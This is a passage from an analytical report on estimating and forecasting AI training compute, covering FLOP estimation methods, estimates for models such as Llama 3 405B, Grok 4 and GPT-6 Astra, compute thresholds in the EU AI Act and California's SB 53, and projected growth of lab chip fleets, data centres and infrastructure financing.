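Other models take the split as given. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assigns half of a lab's compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. It also assumes that a lab needs four times the research compute to double its research speed, so ten times the compute would make research about 3.2 times faster. Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, guessed in an interview quoted in *How do top AI labs vet architecture algorithm changes* that ten times more compute would make the Gemini programme about five times faster. If Douglas is right, moving chips from customers to experiments would speed up research considerably more than the model implies.

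Better data could settle some of this. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research spending among staff, data, experiments and internal inference as one of the biggest unknowns, and they found no data on the share spent on internal inference.

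## Estimating the size of a single training run

Final training runs take a minority of a lab's research compute, but most comparisons between models refer to them, and laws set compute thresholds per model. An estimator can calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data, multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, or infer the total from the model's performance. The choice usually depends on how much the developer has published.

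### Counting the arithmetic

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about:

FLOP = 6 × N × D

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the 6 comes from. Predicting a token takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass takes another four, because the chip has to calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the numbers passed between the model's layers. If the developer trains on the same data several times, D counts every repetition.

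Many recent models divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. For these models, N should be the number of parameters used per token. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

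The formula is less accurate for small models, because a larger share of their parameters are entries in a lookup table, which need no multiplication. For the original transformer of 2017, which had 213 million parameters, the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI counts 7.0 × 10¹⁸ by adding up the layers. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the lookup table is too small a share to matter. The formula also leaves out the computation for comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

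### Counting the chip time

The formula that converts a fleet into FLOP also works for one run: chips × peak speed × utilisation × time. Meta published enough about Llama 3 405B, which it released in 2024, to compare the two calculations. The model has 405 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta also reported 30.84 million H100-hours and a utilisation of 38 to 43% with 16-bit numbers. At 40%, the result is:

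30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second result is 16% higher, probably because Meta measured utilisation while the run was going well, whereas the total hours include restarts and other interruptions. The two calculations agree if average utilisation over all the hours was 34.5%. Large runs typically have a utilisation of 30 to 50%, so an outsider who knew the hours but not the utilisation could have estimated anything from 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count the arithmetic operations when it has enough information.

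Outsiders have to estimate GPT-4's training compute from leaked hardware details. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis by SemiAnalysis that puts the run at around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so 25,000 of them running for 95 days at 30 to 50% utilisation would perform 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to 33% utilisation.

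### Working backwards from test scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute. It then uses each curve to estimate another model's compute from its score, and takes the median estimate across benchmarks. The method is least informative near the top of a curve, where a large increase in compute raises the score by only a point or two.

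To test the method, Epoch AI removed models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴, but it was more accurate for Llama 3 405B.

| Method | Llama 3 405B, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
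| Chip-hours at 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Benchmark scores, leaving out only this model | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Benchmark scores, leaving out all Llama 3 models | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |

The curves go out of date as training methods improve, because a newer model can reach the same score with less compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, which can score higher for the same training compute because they work through a problem at length before answering.

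Training efficiency can differ greatly even between models from the same year. The start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Measured by how well the models predicted unseen text, the advantage was 48-fold on code and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. Anyone who estimated Magic's compute from these results, assuming that it trained as efficiently as DeepSeek, would have overestimated it by the same factors.

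### When the developer publishes little

Epoch AI labels the estimates in its model database by confidence. There should be a 90% chance that a "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. An estimate can be labelled "confident" even if the utilisation rate is unreported, but it is usually labelled "speculative" if the hardware and training time are unreported.

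Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which allows a rough check of that estimate. A dollar figure this vague leaves an uncertainty of almost a factor of ten. A similar statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

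For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI had to reason from these earlier models. Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up Sonnet 3.5, and Opus 4 is larger than either, so training it almost certainly took more compute than training Sonnet 3.5. It might have taken about as much as GPT-4.5 or Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it labels speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The central figure seems a little high for that range, whose geometric midpoint is 1 × 10²⁶. The range also looks narrow, because the estimate is based on another estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

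Even the compute estimates for the models used for comparison are uncertain. In the same table, Epoch AI gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 but only 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, a figure apparently inferred from benchmark scores. An estimate based on hardware is much higher. If GPT-4.5 trained on 63,000 H100s for 122 days at 35% utilisation, the run took 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Those cluster and duration figures are the midpoints of the ranges Epoch AI used to estimate the model's cost. With the smallest cluster and shortest duration in those ranges, and 30% utilisation, the run would still have taken 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

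The hardware estimate is more believable, because inferring compute from performance underestimates any large run that went badly, and GPT-4.5 performed worse than many people expected for its size. Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

### Grok 4

The estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 can be checked against what its developer, then called xAI, disclosed about its hardware. The company said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, at a scale comparable to pretraining. At 30% utilisation, that cluster would need 97 days to do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cluster reached its full size in February 2025 and Grok 4 came out in July, so there was enough time, especially if some of the pretraining dated from Grok 3.

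The cost is also consistent with 97 days of training on 200,000 GPUs, which is about 470 million chip-hours. Epoch AI has put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, or about $1.07 per chip-hour. This is less than the market rent for an H100 at the time, but xAI owned its chips.

A different calculation gives nearly twice as much. If Grok 4 inherited 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining from Grok 3 and reinforcement learning took the same amount again, the total would be 9.2 × 10²⁶. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP but calls them dubious, because other estimates were closer to 10²⁶. The total would be lower if xAI meant that reinforcement learning matched pretraining in chip time, which it may have, rather than in arithmetic. Chips achieve much lower utilisation in reinforcement learning, and at a third of the pretraining rate, the same chip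 time would bring the total to only 6.1 × 10²⁶. The figure for Grok 4 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered GPT model. GPT-5 would have needed more than 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, and You told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ would take at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI's fleet at the start of 2025 was perhaps equivalent to 400,000 to 500,000 H100s. OpenAI also needed those chips for customers and experiments, and You thought tying up half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible".

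OpenAI also had a way to improve its models with less compute. Epoch AI explains that most language models used to receive about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Tripling post-training compute therefore added very little to the total, and around September 2024, researchers found methods for training reasoning models that made it at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

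Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. A lab that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could therefore take a smaller base model than GPT-4.5, train it with much more reinforcement learning, and still get better results in areas such as coding and search.

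Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time to apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Reinforcement learning requires good training tasks, which take time to design, and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI had reasons to hurry, because Anthropic was ahead in coding and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI was unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a small one.

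OpenAI has not published the compute for either model, so this argument rests on the company's incentives and constraints. A small base model would not prove that the run was small, because by the 6 × N × D formula, a model with a quarter of GPT-4.5's parameters would take just as much compute if OpenAI trained it on four times as many tokens. Epoch AI nonetheless considers it "very likely" that GPT-4.5 took more compute. The shortage of chips and time is a good reason to agree, since a long run on a small model would have needed both.

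### Whether GPT-6 reversed this

Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Labs could scale up reinforcement learning quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months, only because they had started from so little. At that pace, a lab that started with post-training compute at 1% of pretraining compute would make the two equal after eight months, and any further growth would then require a much larger total budget. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. The main risk to the forecast was a shortage of good pretraining data or reinforcement learning tasks.

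The forecast was almost certainly right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The GPUs were Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Even if "largest" referred only to the number of chips, 100,000 of them would match the estimated compute of GPT-4.5's run in about a month. They would take about two months to match the compute implied by the largest cluster and longest duration in Epoch AI's ranges.

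PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* describes the hardware as 100,000 server racks, but the figure must refer to GPUs. At 72 GPUs per rack, 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, or about 18 million H100e, nearly all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The article also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that the training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs.

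OpenAI has also published evidence about pretraining alone. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports how well its base models predict unseen text before any reinforcement learning. It measures this by log-perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

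A return to larger pretraining runs would produce this pattern, but so would better data or methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that plotting the same chart against training FLOP would help. OpenAI published the results by date, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of more compute from that of better data or methods.

### The largest known run

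OpenAI has not disclosed how long GPT-6 Astra's run lasted, so any estimate of its FLOP depends on assumptions. A GB200 has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. 100,000 of them would perform 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation, or 1.3 × 10²⁷ in 150 days at 40%. At 30% utilisation, Astra would have passed Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after 77 days. If a large share of the run was reinforcement learning and average utilisation was only 20%, passing Grok 4 would have taken 116 days. The runs of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 lasted three to four months or more, so Astra's was probably larger than Grok 4's.

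In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but the summary may be out of date because it also lists Amazon's Indiana campus, not Colossus 2, as the largest AI data centre. Grok 4 is the largest run with a FLOP estimate from Epoch AI, and GPT-6 Astra is probably the largest run that a developer has described in any detail.

| Model | Estimated training compute, FLOP | Main evidence |
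|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Leaked number of chips and duration |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Published parameters and tokens |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with related models |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | Estimated cluster and duration |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, duration and company statements |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Consistent with the known cluster and cost |
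| GPT-6 Astra | 6 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Disclosed number of chips, assumed duration |

Anthropic and Google seem to have released no comparable details about Claude Fable or Gemini 4. Either company could have done a run as large as Astra's. One-fifth of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, running for four months at 35% utilisation, would do 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a fifth of Google DeepMind's would do 1.1 × 10²⁷. Whether they used their chips this way is unknown.

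Grok 5 could exceed all of these, but SpaceXAI had not released it by early December 2026. Elon Musk gave its size as 6 trillion parameters in November 2025, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In April 2026, he said Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he did not say which would become Grok 5.

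Estimating training compute from a parameter count also requires the number of training tokens and the share of parameters used for each token. If Grok 5 has 6 trillion parameters, uses 5 to 20% of them per token and trains on 30 to 60 trillion tokens, its pretraining would take between 5 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reinforcement learning could double that.

The available chips would allow a bigger run. 凤凰网 reports that SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic covers about 325,000 GPUs. Colossus 1 has 230,000, so the other 95,000 or so would be at Colossus 2. If these are Blackwells, they amount to about 240,000 H100e. Subtracting them and Google's share would leave SpaceXAI with at most 0.96 million H100e at the site. A quarter of that, running for 90 days at 30% utilisation, would do slightly more computing than Grok 4's training took.

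### What counts as one run

These estimates treat training as a single job with a beginning and an end, which describes Llama 3 405B better than current models. Epoch AI counts pretraining together with the training of any existing model the developer built on, and records fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) separately. It doesn't list different versions of the same base model as separate large runs, because then everyone who adapted Llama 3 405B for a small task would be credited with a training run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

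This convention worked well when fine-tuning took about 1% of the total. It is harder to apply when reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining and the lab releases an update every few weeks. Suppose a lab spends 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a base model and then 1 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning for each of four successive versions, each continuing from the last. The fourth version took 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the count includes all the earlier training, or 1 × 10²⁶ if it includes only the new training. Adding the cumulative totals of all four versions would give 2.6 × 10²⁷, more than three times what the lab used.

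Reinforcement learning also needs a different formula. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes another 6N, for a total of about 8N per token. The total is higher if the lab generates attempts that it never trains on, or uses a second model to grade them. Axios reports that OpenAI said other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's description of the run includes the compute for those models.

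The result depends even more on the definition when one model learns from another. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the training of a larger model that generated its data. Suppose a developer has Llama 3 405B write 10 trillion tokens and trains a model with 50 billion parameters on them:

| What the count includes | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
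| Also generating the data | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Also training Llama 3 405B | 4.9 × 10²⁵ |

The largest total is 16 times the smallest, and each total can be right for some purpose. The smallest is the compute another developer would need to repeat the work with the same data, and the largest is what it would need to start from scratch. But a developer often trains the larger model for other reasons, and assigning all its training compute to every model that learns from it would count the same compute many times.

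### Compute thresholds in law

The small model in this example would be below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the narrowest definition and above it by the other two. The threshold applies to the cumulative compute used for training. According to one of the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret the law, this includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning when they serve to improve the model before deployment. Generating the data would therefore count, which would put the small model just over the threshold. The recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

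California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model. A lab therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into a base model and a series of updates. Unlike the EU's recital, the definition does not mention synthetic data, so a capable small model distilled from a larger one may stay below the threshold.

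In mid-2025, Epoch AI expected the EU not to regulate fine-tuned versions of a model separately unless they significantly changed the original model's level of risk. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use compute as the test. A company that modifies another company's model generally takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires.

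Developers can usually tell whether a model is above a threshold because they know their own chip-hours, but outsiders often can't. In its 2025 search, Epoch AI identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Some of the 33 were also close calls. Inflection-2.5, for example, reportedly took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI listed it at 10²⁵ anyway because it performed better than Inflection-2, which had taken 10²⁵ FLOP according to its developer. The range for Claude Opus 4 includes values above and below California's threshold.

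Near the frontier, this uncertainty matters less each year, because new models are far above the thresholds. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Efficient models well below the thresholds are the harder cases. Magic used roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro in predicting text. That is about half of GPT-3's pretraining compute and about a sixtieth of the EU's threshold.

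Pachocki proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity and use the results to inform shared safety standards. This would measure what the training achieved, so regulators would not have to decide whose compute to count. But developers would all have to test their models on the same unseen text, and OpenAI's published results are based on a private dataset from its own codebase.

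## Projecting trends forward and the limits on growth

Most forecasts of AI compute extend a past growth rate. The result depends heavily on which rate is used, because the largest training runs, the labs' chip fleets and the world's supply of chips have grown at very different speeds.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs | 5-fold (4 to 6) | 5.2 months | Since 2020 |
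| OpenAI's fleet, in H100e | about 4-fold | 6 months | 2023 to 2025 |
| Largest single data centre, in H100e | 3.3-fold | 7 months | Since August 2024 |
| Largest single data centre, in power | 2.3-fold | 10 months | Since mid-2024 |
| Chips sold worldwide each quarter, in H100e | 2.5-fold | 9 months | Since 2024 |

The figure for training runs comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It also reports that the cost of these runs has risen 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more computing each year. The three numbers are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. OpenAI's rate has a much weaker basis, because its fleet's growth of 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025 gives only two years of data, too few to establish a trend.

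Over two years, growth of fivefold a year multiplies a quantity by 25, and growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies it by about 6. These rates can't all continue for long, because a training run uses part of a lab's fleet of chips, and that fleet is part of the world's supply. Training compute can grow faster than the fleet only if runs use a larger share of the fleet's chip time, and the fleet can grow faster than the world's supply only if the lab takes chips that someone else would have used.

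### Why the world's growth rate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By October, its estimate was 2.5-fold. Both estimates are based on the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, and they differ mainly in the period they cover. The January estimate starts in 2022, so it includes the rush for H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The October estimate leaves out 2023, when, according to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold.

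The effect is visible in the January data. In the third quarter of 2023, Nvidia sold 4.6 times as much computing power as it had a year earlier. The combined computing power of Nvidia's and Google's chips then grew 2.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2024 and 3.1-fold in the year after that, so growth dropped after the surge but did not keep falling. AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data only at the start of 2024, when they supplied a quarter of the computing power sold. Adding them partway through makes the 3.3 figure slightly too high, though Epoch AI considers the difference minimal.

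Growth may have slowed a little more since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests any slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its July quarter.

The world's stock of chips has grown slightly faster than quarterly sales. It roughly tripled in 2025, from 6.7 to 20 million H100e, so chip makers sold about 13.3 million that year. If annual sales grow 2.5-fold each year, they will add 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027. The stock would then grow 2.7-fold and then 2.6-fold, reaching about 136 million H100e. A forecaster who assumed that the stock would grow 3.3-fold in both years would get 218 million, 60% more.

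### A training run in mid-2027

A simple projection starts with Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. If training compute grows four to five times a year, it would increase 16 to 25 times in two years, so the largest run of mid-2027 would use between 8 × 10²⁷ and 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Another approach is to ask what one large data centre could do. Suppose a lab has a site with 1.8 million H100e in early 2027. This is about a fifth more than Colossus 2 had at the end of November 2026, so it is a plausible size for that site by then. If the lab uses the whole site for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the result with 16-bit numbers is:

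1,800,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

With 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI understands the major labs now use for training, it is 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. In practice, the result would probably lie between the two.

| Method | Assumption | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend | 4-fold a year | 0.8 × 10²⁸ |
| Extending the trend | 5-fold a year | 1.25 × 10²⁸ |
| One site for 90 days | 16-bit numbers | 0.55 × 10²⁸ |
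| One site for 90 days | 8-bit numbers | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |

The two methods agree fairly well, but both are illustrations. Their agreement shows only that the hardware could keep up with the trend, and labs may not use the hardware this way. SpaceXAI, for example, rents about 0.5 million H100e at Colossus 2 to Google and Anthropic. If the site had 1.8 million, SpaceXAI would have at most 1.3 million left, and the 16-bit result would fall to 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A longer run would raise that result, and the economic limit on a run's length is nearly nine months.

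Growth may already have fallen below the trend. GPT-6 Astra came out 14 months after Grok 4. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the largest run would have reached 2.5 to 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, but Astra probably used 0.6 to 1.3 × 10²⁷. Measured from GPT-4 in March 2023, the largest run with a usable estimate has grown only 2.6- to 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic or Google may have trained something larger without disclosing it, and Epoch AI says it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Four- to fivefold annual growth from Astra would give only 1.7 to 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2027, so a few times 10²⁷ seems a better guess for that date than 10²⁸.

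Astra's training run was small because OpenAI gave it a small share of its chips. GPT-4.5 trained on about 63,000 H100s, or 30% of the perhaps 200,000 that OpenAI had at the time. Astra's share fell to 7 or 8%, since it used 100,000 GPUs (about 250,000 H100e) when OpenAI's fleet was probably between 3 and 3.5 million H100e in mid-2026. If OpenAI has 8 to 11 million H100e in spring 2027, a 90-day run at 16-bit precision would use around 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with Astra's share of the fleet, and 8 × 10²⁷ to 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP with GPT-4.5's share. The size of the largest run in 2027 therefore depends more on how a lab divides its fleet than on how fast the fleet grows.

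### Training across several sites

A lab can also exceed the capacity of one site by spreading a run over several. In a June 2026 timeline of data centres, Epoch AI lists three large sites that OpenAI uses: Abilene, planned to reach 1.0 million H100e in November; Fairwater Atlanta, with 0.74 million from June; and Fairwater Wisconsin, with 0.89 million from February 2027. Together they would have 2.6 million H100e, enough for 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days with 16-bit numbers. Microsoft uses part of the two Fairwater sites, so OpenAI could not count on all of this capacity.

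Splitting a training run between cities is harder because the chips must exchange large amounts of data. In pretraining, chips process different pieces of text at the same time and must regularly combine the corrections they calculate for the model's parameters. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, a full set of corrections takes up 20 terabytes at two bytes each. Links between cities carry much less data than links within a building, so the chips may have to wait, or the lab may have to combine the corrections less often and lose some efficiency. The problem is not prohibitive, since Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres.

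Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Each site can hold a copy of the model, generate attempts at tasks and send back only the results, which are small. As reinforcement learning takes up more of training, the size of the largest single site limits the largest training run less.

### How long the labs can outgrow the world

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI calculated how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips. Suppose the two labs together have 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the world grows threefold. Their share after t years is:

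share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

You presents a "naïve illustration" in which frontier labs' share of the world's computing power doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, the labs' computing power can grow no faster than the world's. The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates.

| Labs' growth per year | World's growth per year | Years to reach 40% | Years to reach 80% |
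|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3.3-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.9 | 5.8 |

The starting share is reasonable, since OpenAI and Anthropic had about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is 18% of the world's running chips with a deployment lag of one quarter and 24% with a lag of two. Threefold growth for the world looks too high, because the October sales data suggest that the stock grows about 2.6-fold. With 2.6-fold growth, the labs would reach a 40% share in mid-2027 instead of mid-2028.

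An 80% share is not realistic, though. DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI together had 20% of running compute at the end of 2025. If they kept that share, OpenAI and Anthropic could reach 80% only if no AI chips were left for anyone else, including Chinese companies, Google's and Meta's advertising systems, and everyone who runs open models. A ceiling of around 50% seems more plausible. The two labs would reach it in early 2029 at You's rates, or in early 2028 if the world's stock grows 2.6-fold.

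Chip owners may also refuse to rent out more. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Several of them compete with the labs they supply. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted by Forlini, that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". So far, though, the owners have found renting to the labs attractive, and AI 2027 projects that the leading labs will take a growing share of the world's chips.

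Once the labs can no longer increase their share of the industry's computing power, fourfold annual growth would require the whole industry to grow fourfold each year. If chips provide 49% more computing per dollar each year, spending on them would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. Starting from the $1 trillion that You suggests for 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, around 7% of the world's current economic output. You thinks this could happen only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

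Compute would still grow if spending stopped rising. If the world's stock of compute reached 136 million H100e at the end of 2027 and spending then stayed flat, the chips bought in 2028 would bring it to about 260 million. The labs' compute would go from quadrupling each year to roughly doubling.

### What the labs plan to have

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI forecasts internally that it will have a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If this means 12 GW at the end of that year, OpenAI's capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, compared with about threefold a year before that. Some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026.

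In You's reading, the outside forecasts imply another year of roughly fourfold growth in H100e, but this looks slightly too high for OpenAI. Growing from 1.9 GW to between 5 and 6 GW adds 3.1 to 4.1 GW. Most of the chips available in 2026 were Blackwells, which provide 1,140 to 1,210 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, OpenAI would end the year with 5.3 to 6.7 million H100e, or 3.0 to 3.8 times what it started with.

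The same conversion for 12 GW gives 14 million H100e at the end of 2027, or growth of only 2.8-fold a year. To quadruple each year, OpenAI would need 28 million by then, and the chips it added would have to do more than twice as much computing per watt as a GB200. Rubin and OpenAI's custom chips will help, but nearly all the added chips would have to be of these kinds. At 2.8-fold a year, OpenAI's computing power would grow only slightly faster than the world's, and the headroom would last for many years.

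The forecast that Anthropic would have 5 to 6 GW by December 2026 is hard to believe. Its third-quarter spending implied an average fleet of 1.7 to 2.3 million H100e, which would draw roughly 2 to 2.5 GW. Anthropic would have had to double its power in a few months to reach 5 GW. The forecasters may have counted capacity that was ready for chips but had none installed yet. A total of 3 to 4 GW seems more likely.

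Plans for single sites are more specific. The table combines Epoch AI's June timeline with its more recent figures for Colossus 2 and Meta's Hyperion.

| Site | User | Capacity, million H100e | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI and its tenants | 1.5 | November 2026 (estimated) |
| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | 2.0 | October 2027 (planned) |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Unknown | 3.5 | November 2027 (planned) |
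| Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 | January 2028 (planned) |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI | 2.0 | January 2028 (planned) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1.7 | March 2028 (planned) |

Colossus 2 is almost exactly on the seven-month trend. The line Epoch AI fitted in June reaches about 1.4 million H100e at the end of November and 5 million by January 2028, which is well above any site in the table. A company could still exceed its plans by installing newer chips in a building already under construction, but it could hardly start a new gigawatt site now and finish by then, because these sites take about two years to build.

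Delays are also common. The June timeline had the Indiana campus reaching 0.82 million H100e on 21 June, but Epoch AI later moved the date to October. Hyperion's schedule is especially ambitious. The timeline showed no capacity there on 1 December 2026, so Meta would have to install 3.7 million H100e in 13 months, while SpaceX added 1.2 million at Colossus 2 in about the same time.

### Whether the money will run out

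The large cloud companies and Meta expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Some of this money pays for leases, future power and the upkeep of existing systems, so the total overstates chip purchases. With other companies included, Epoch AI expected spending at an annual rate close to $1 trillion, or about 3% of US GDP.

Capital spending by the largest companies has been rising about 70% a year. Computing per dollar improves 49% a year, so together they imply that new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the same as the observed growth in chip sales. If spending grew only 30% a year, new capacity would grow 1.9-fold. These companies already use most of their operating profits for the buildout, so they will increasingly have to borrow or leave the borrowing to others.

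Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how debt finances Anthropic's computing infrastructure. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion of annualised revenue, Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt connected with it. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this for more than 1 GW of TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Five other projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power.

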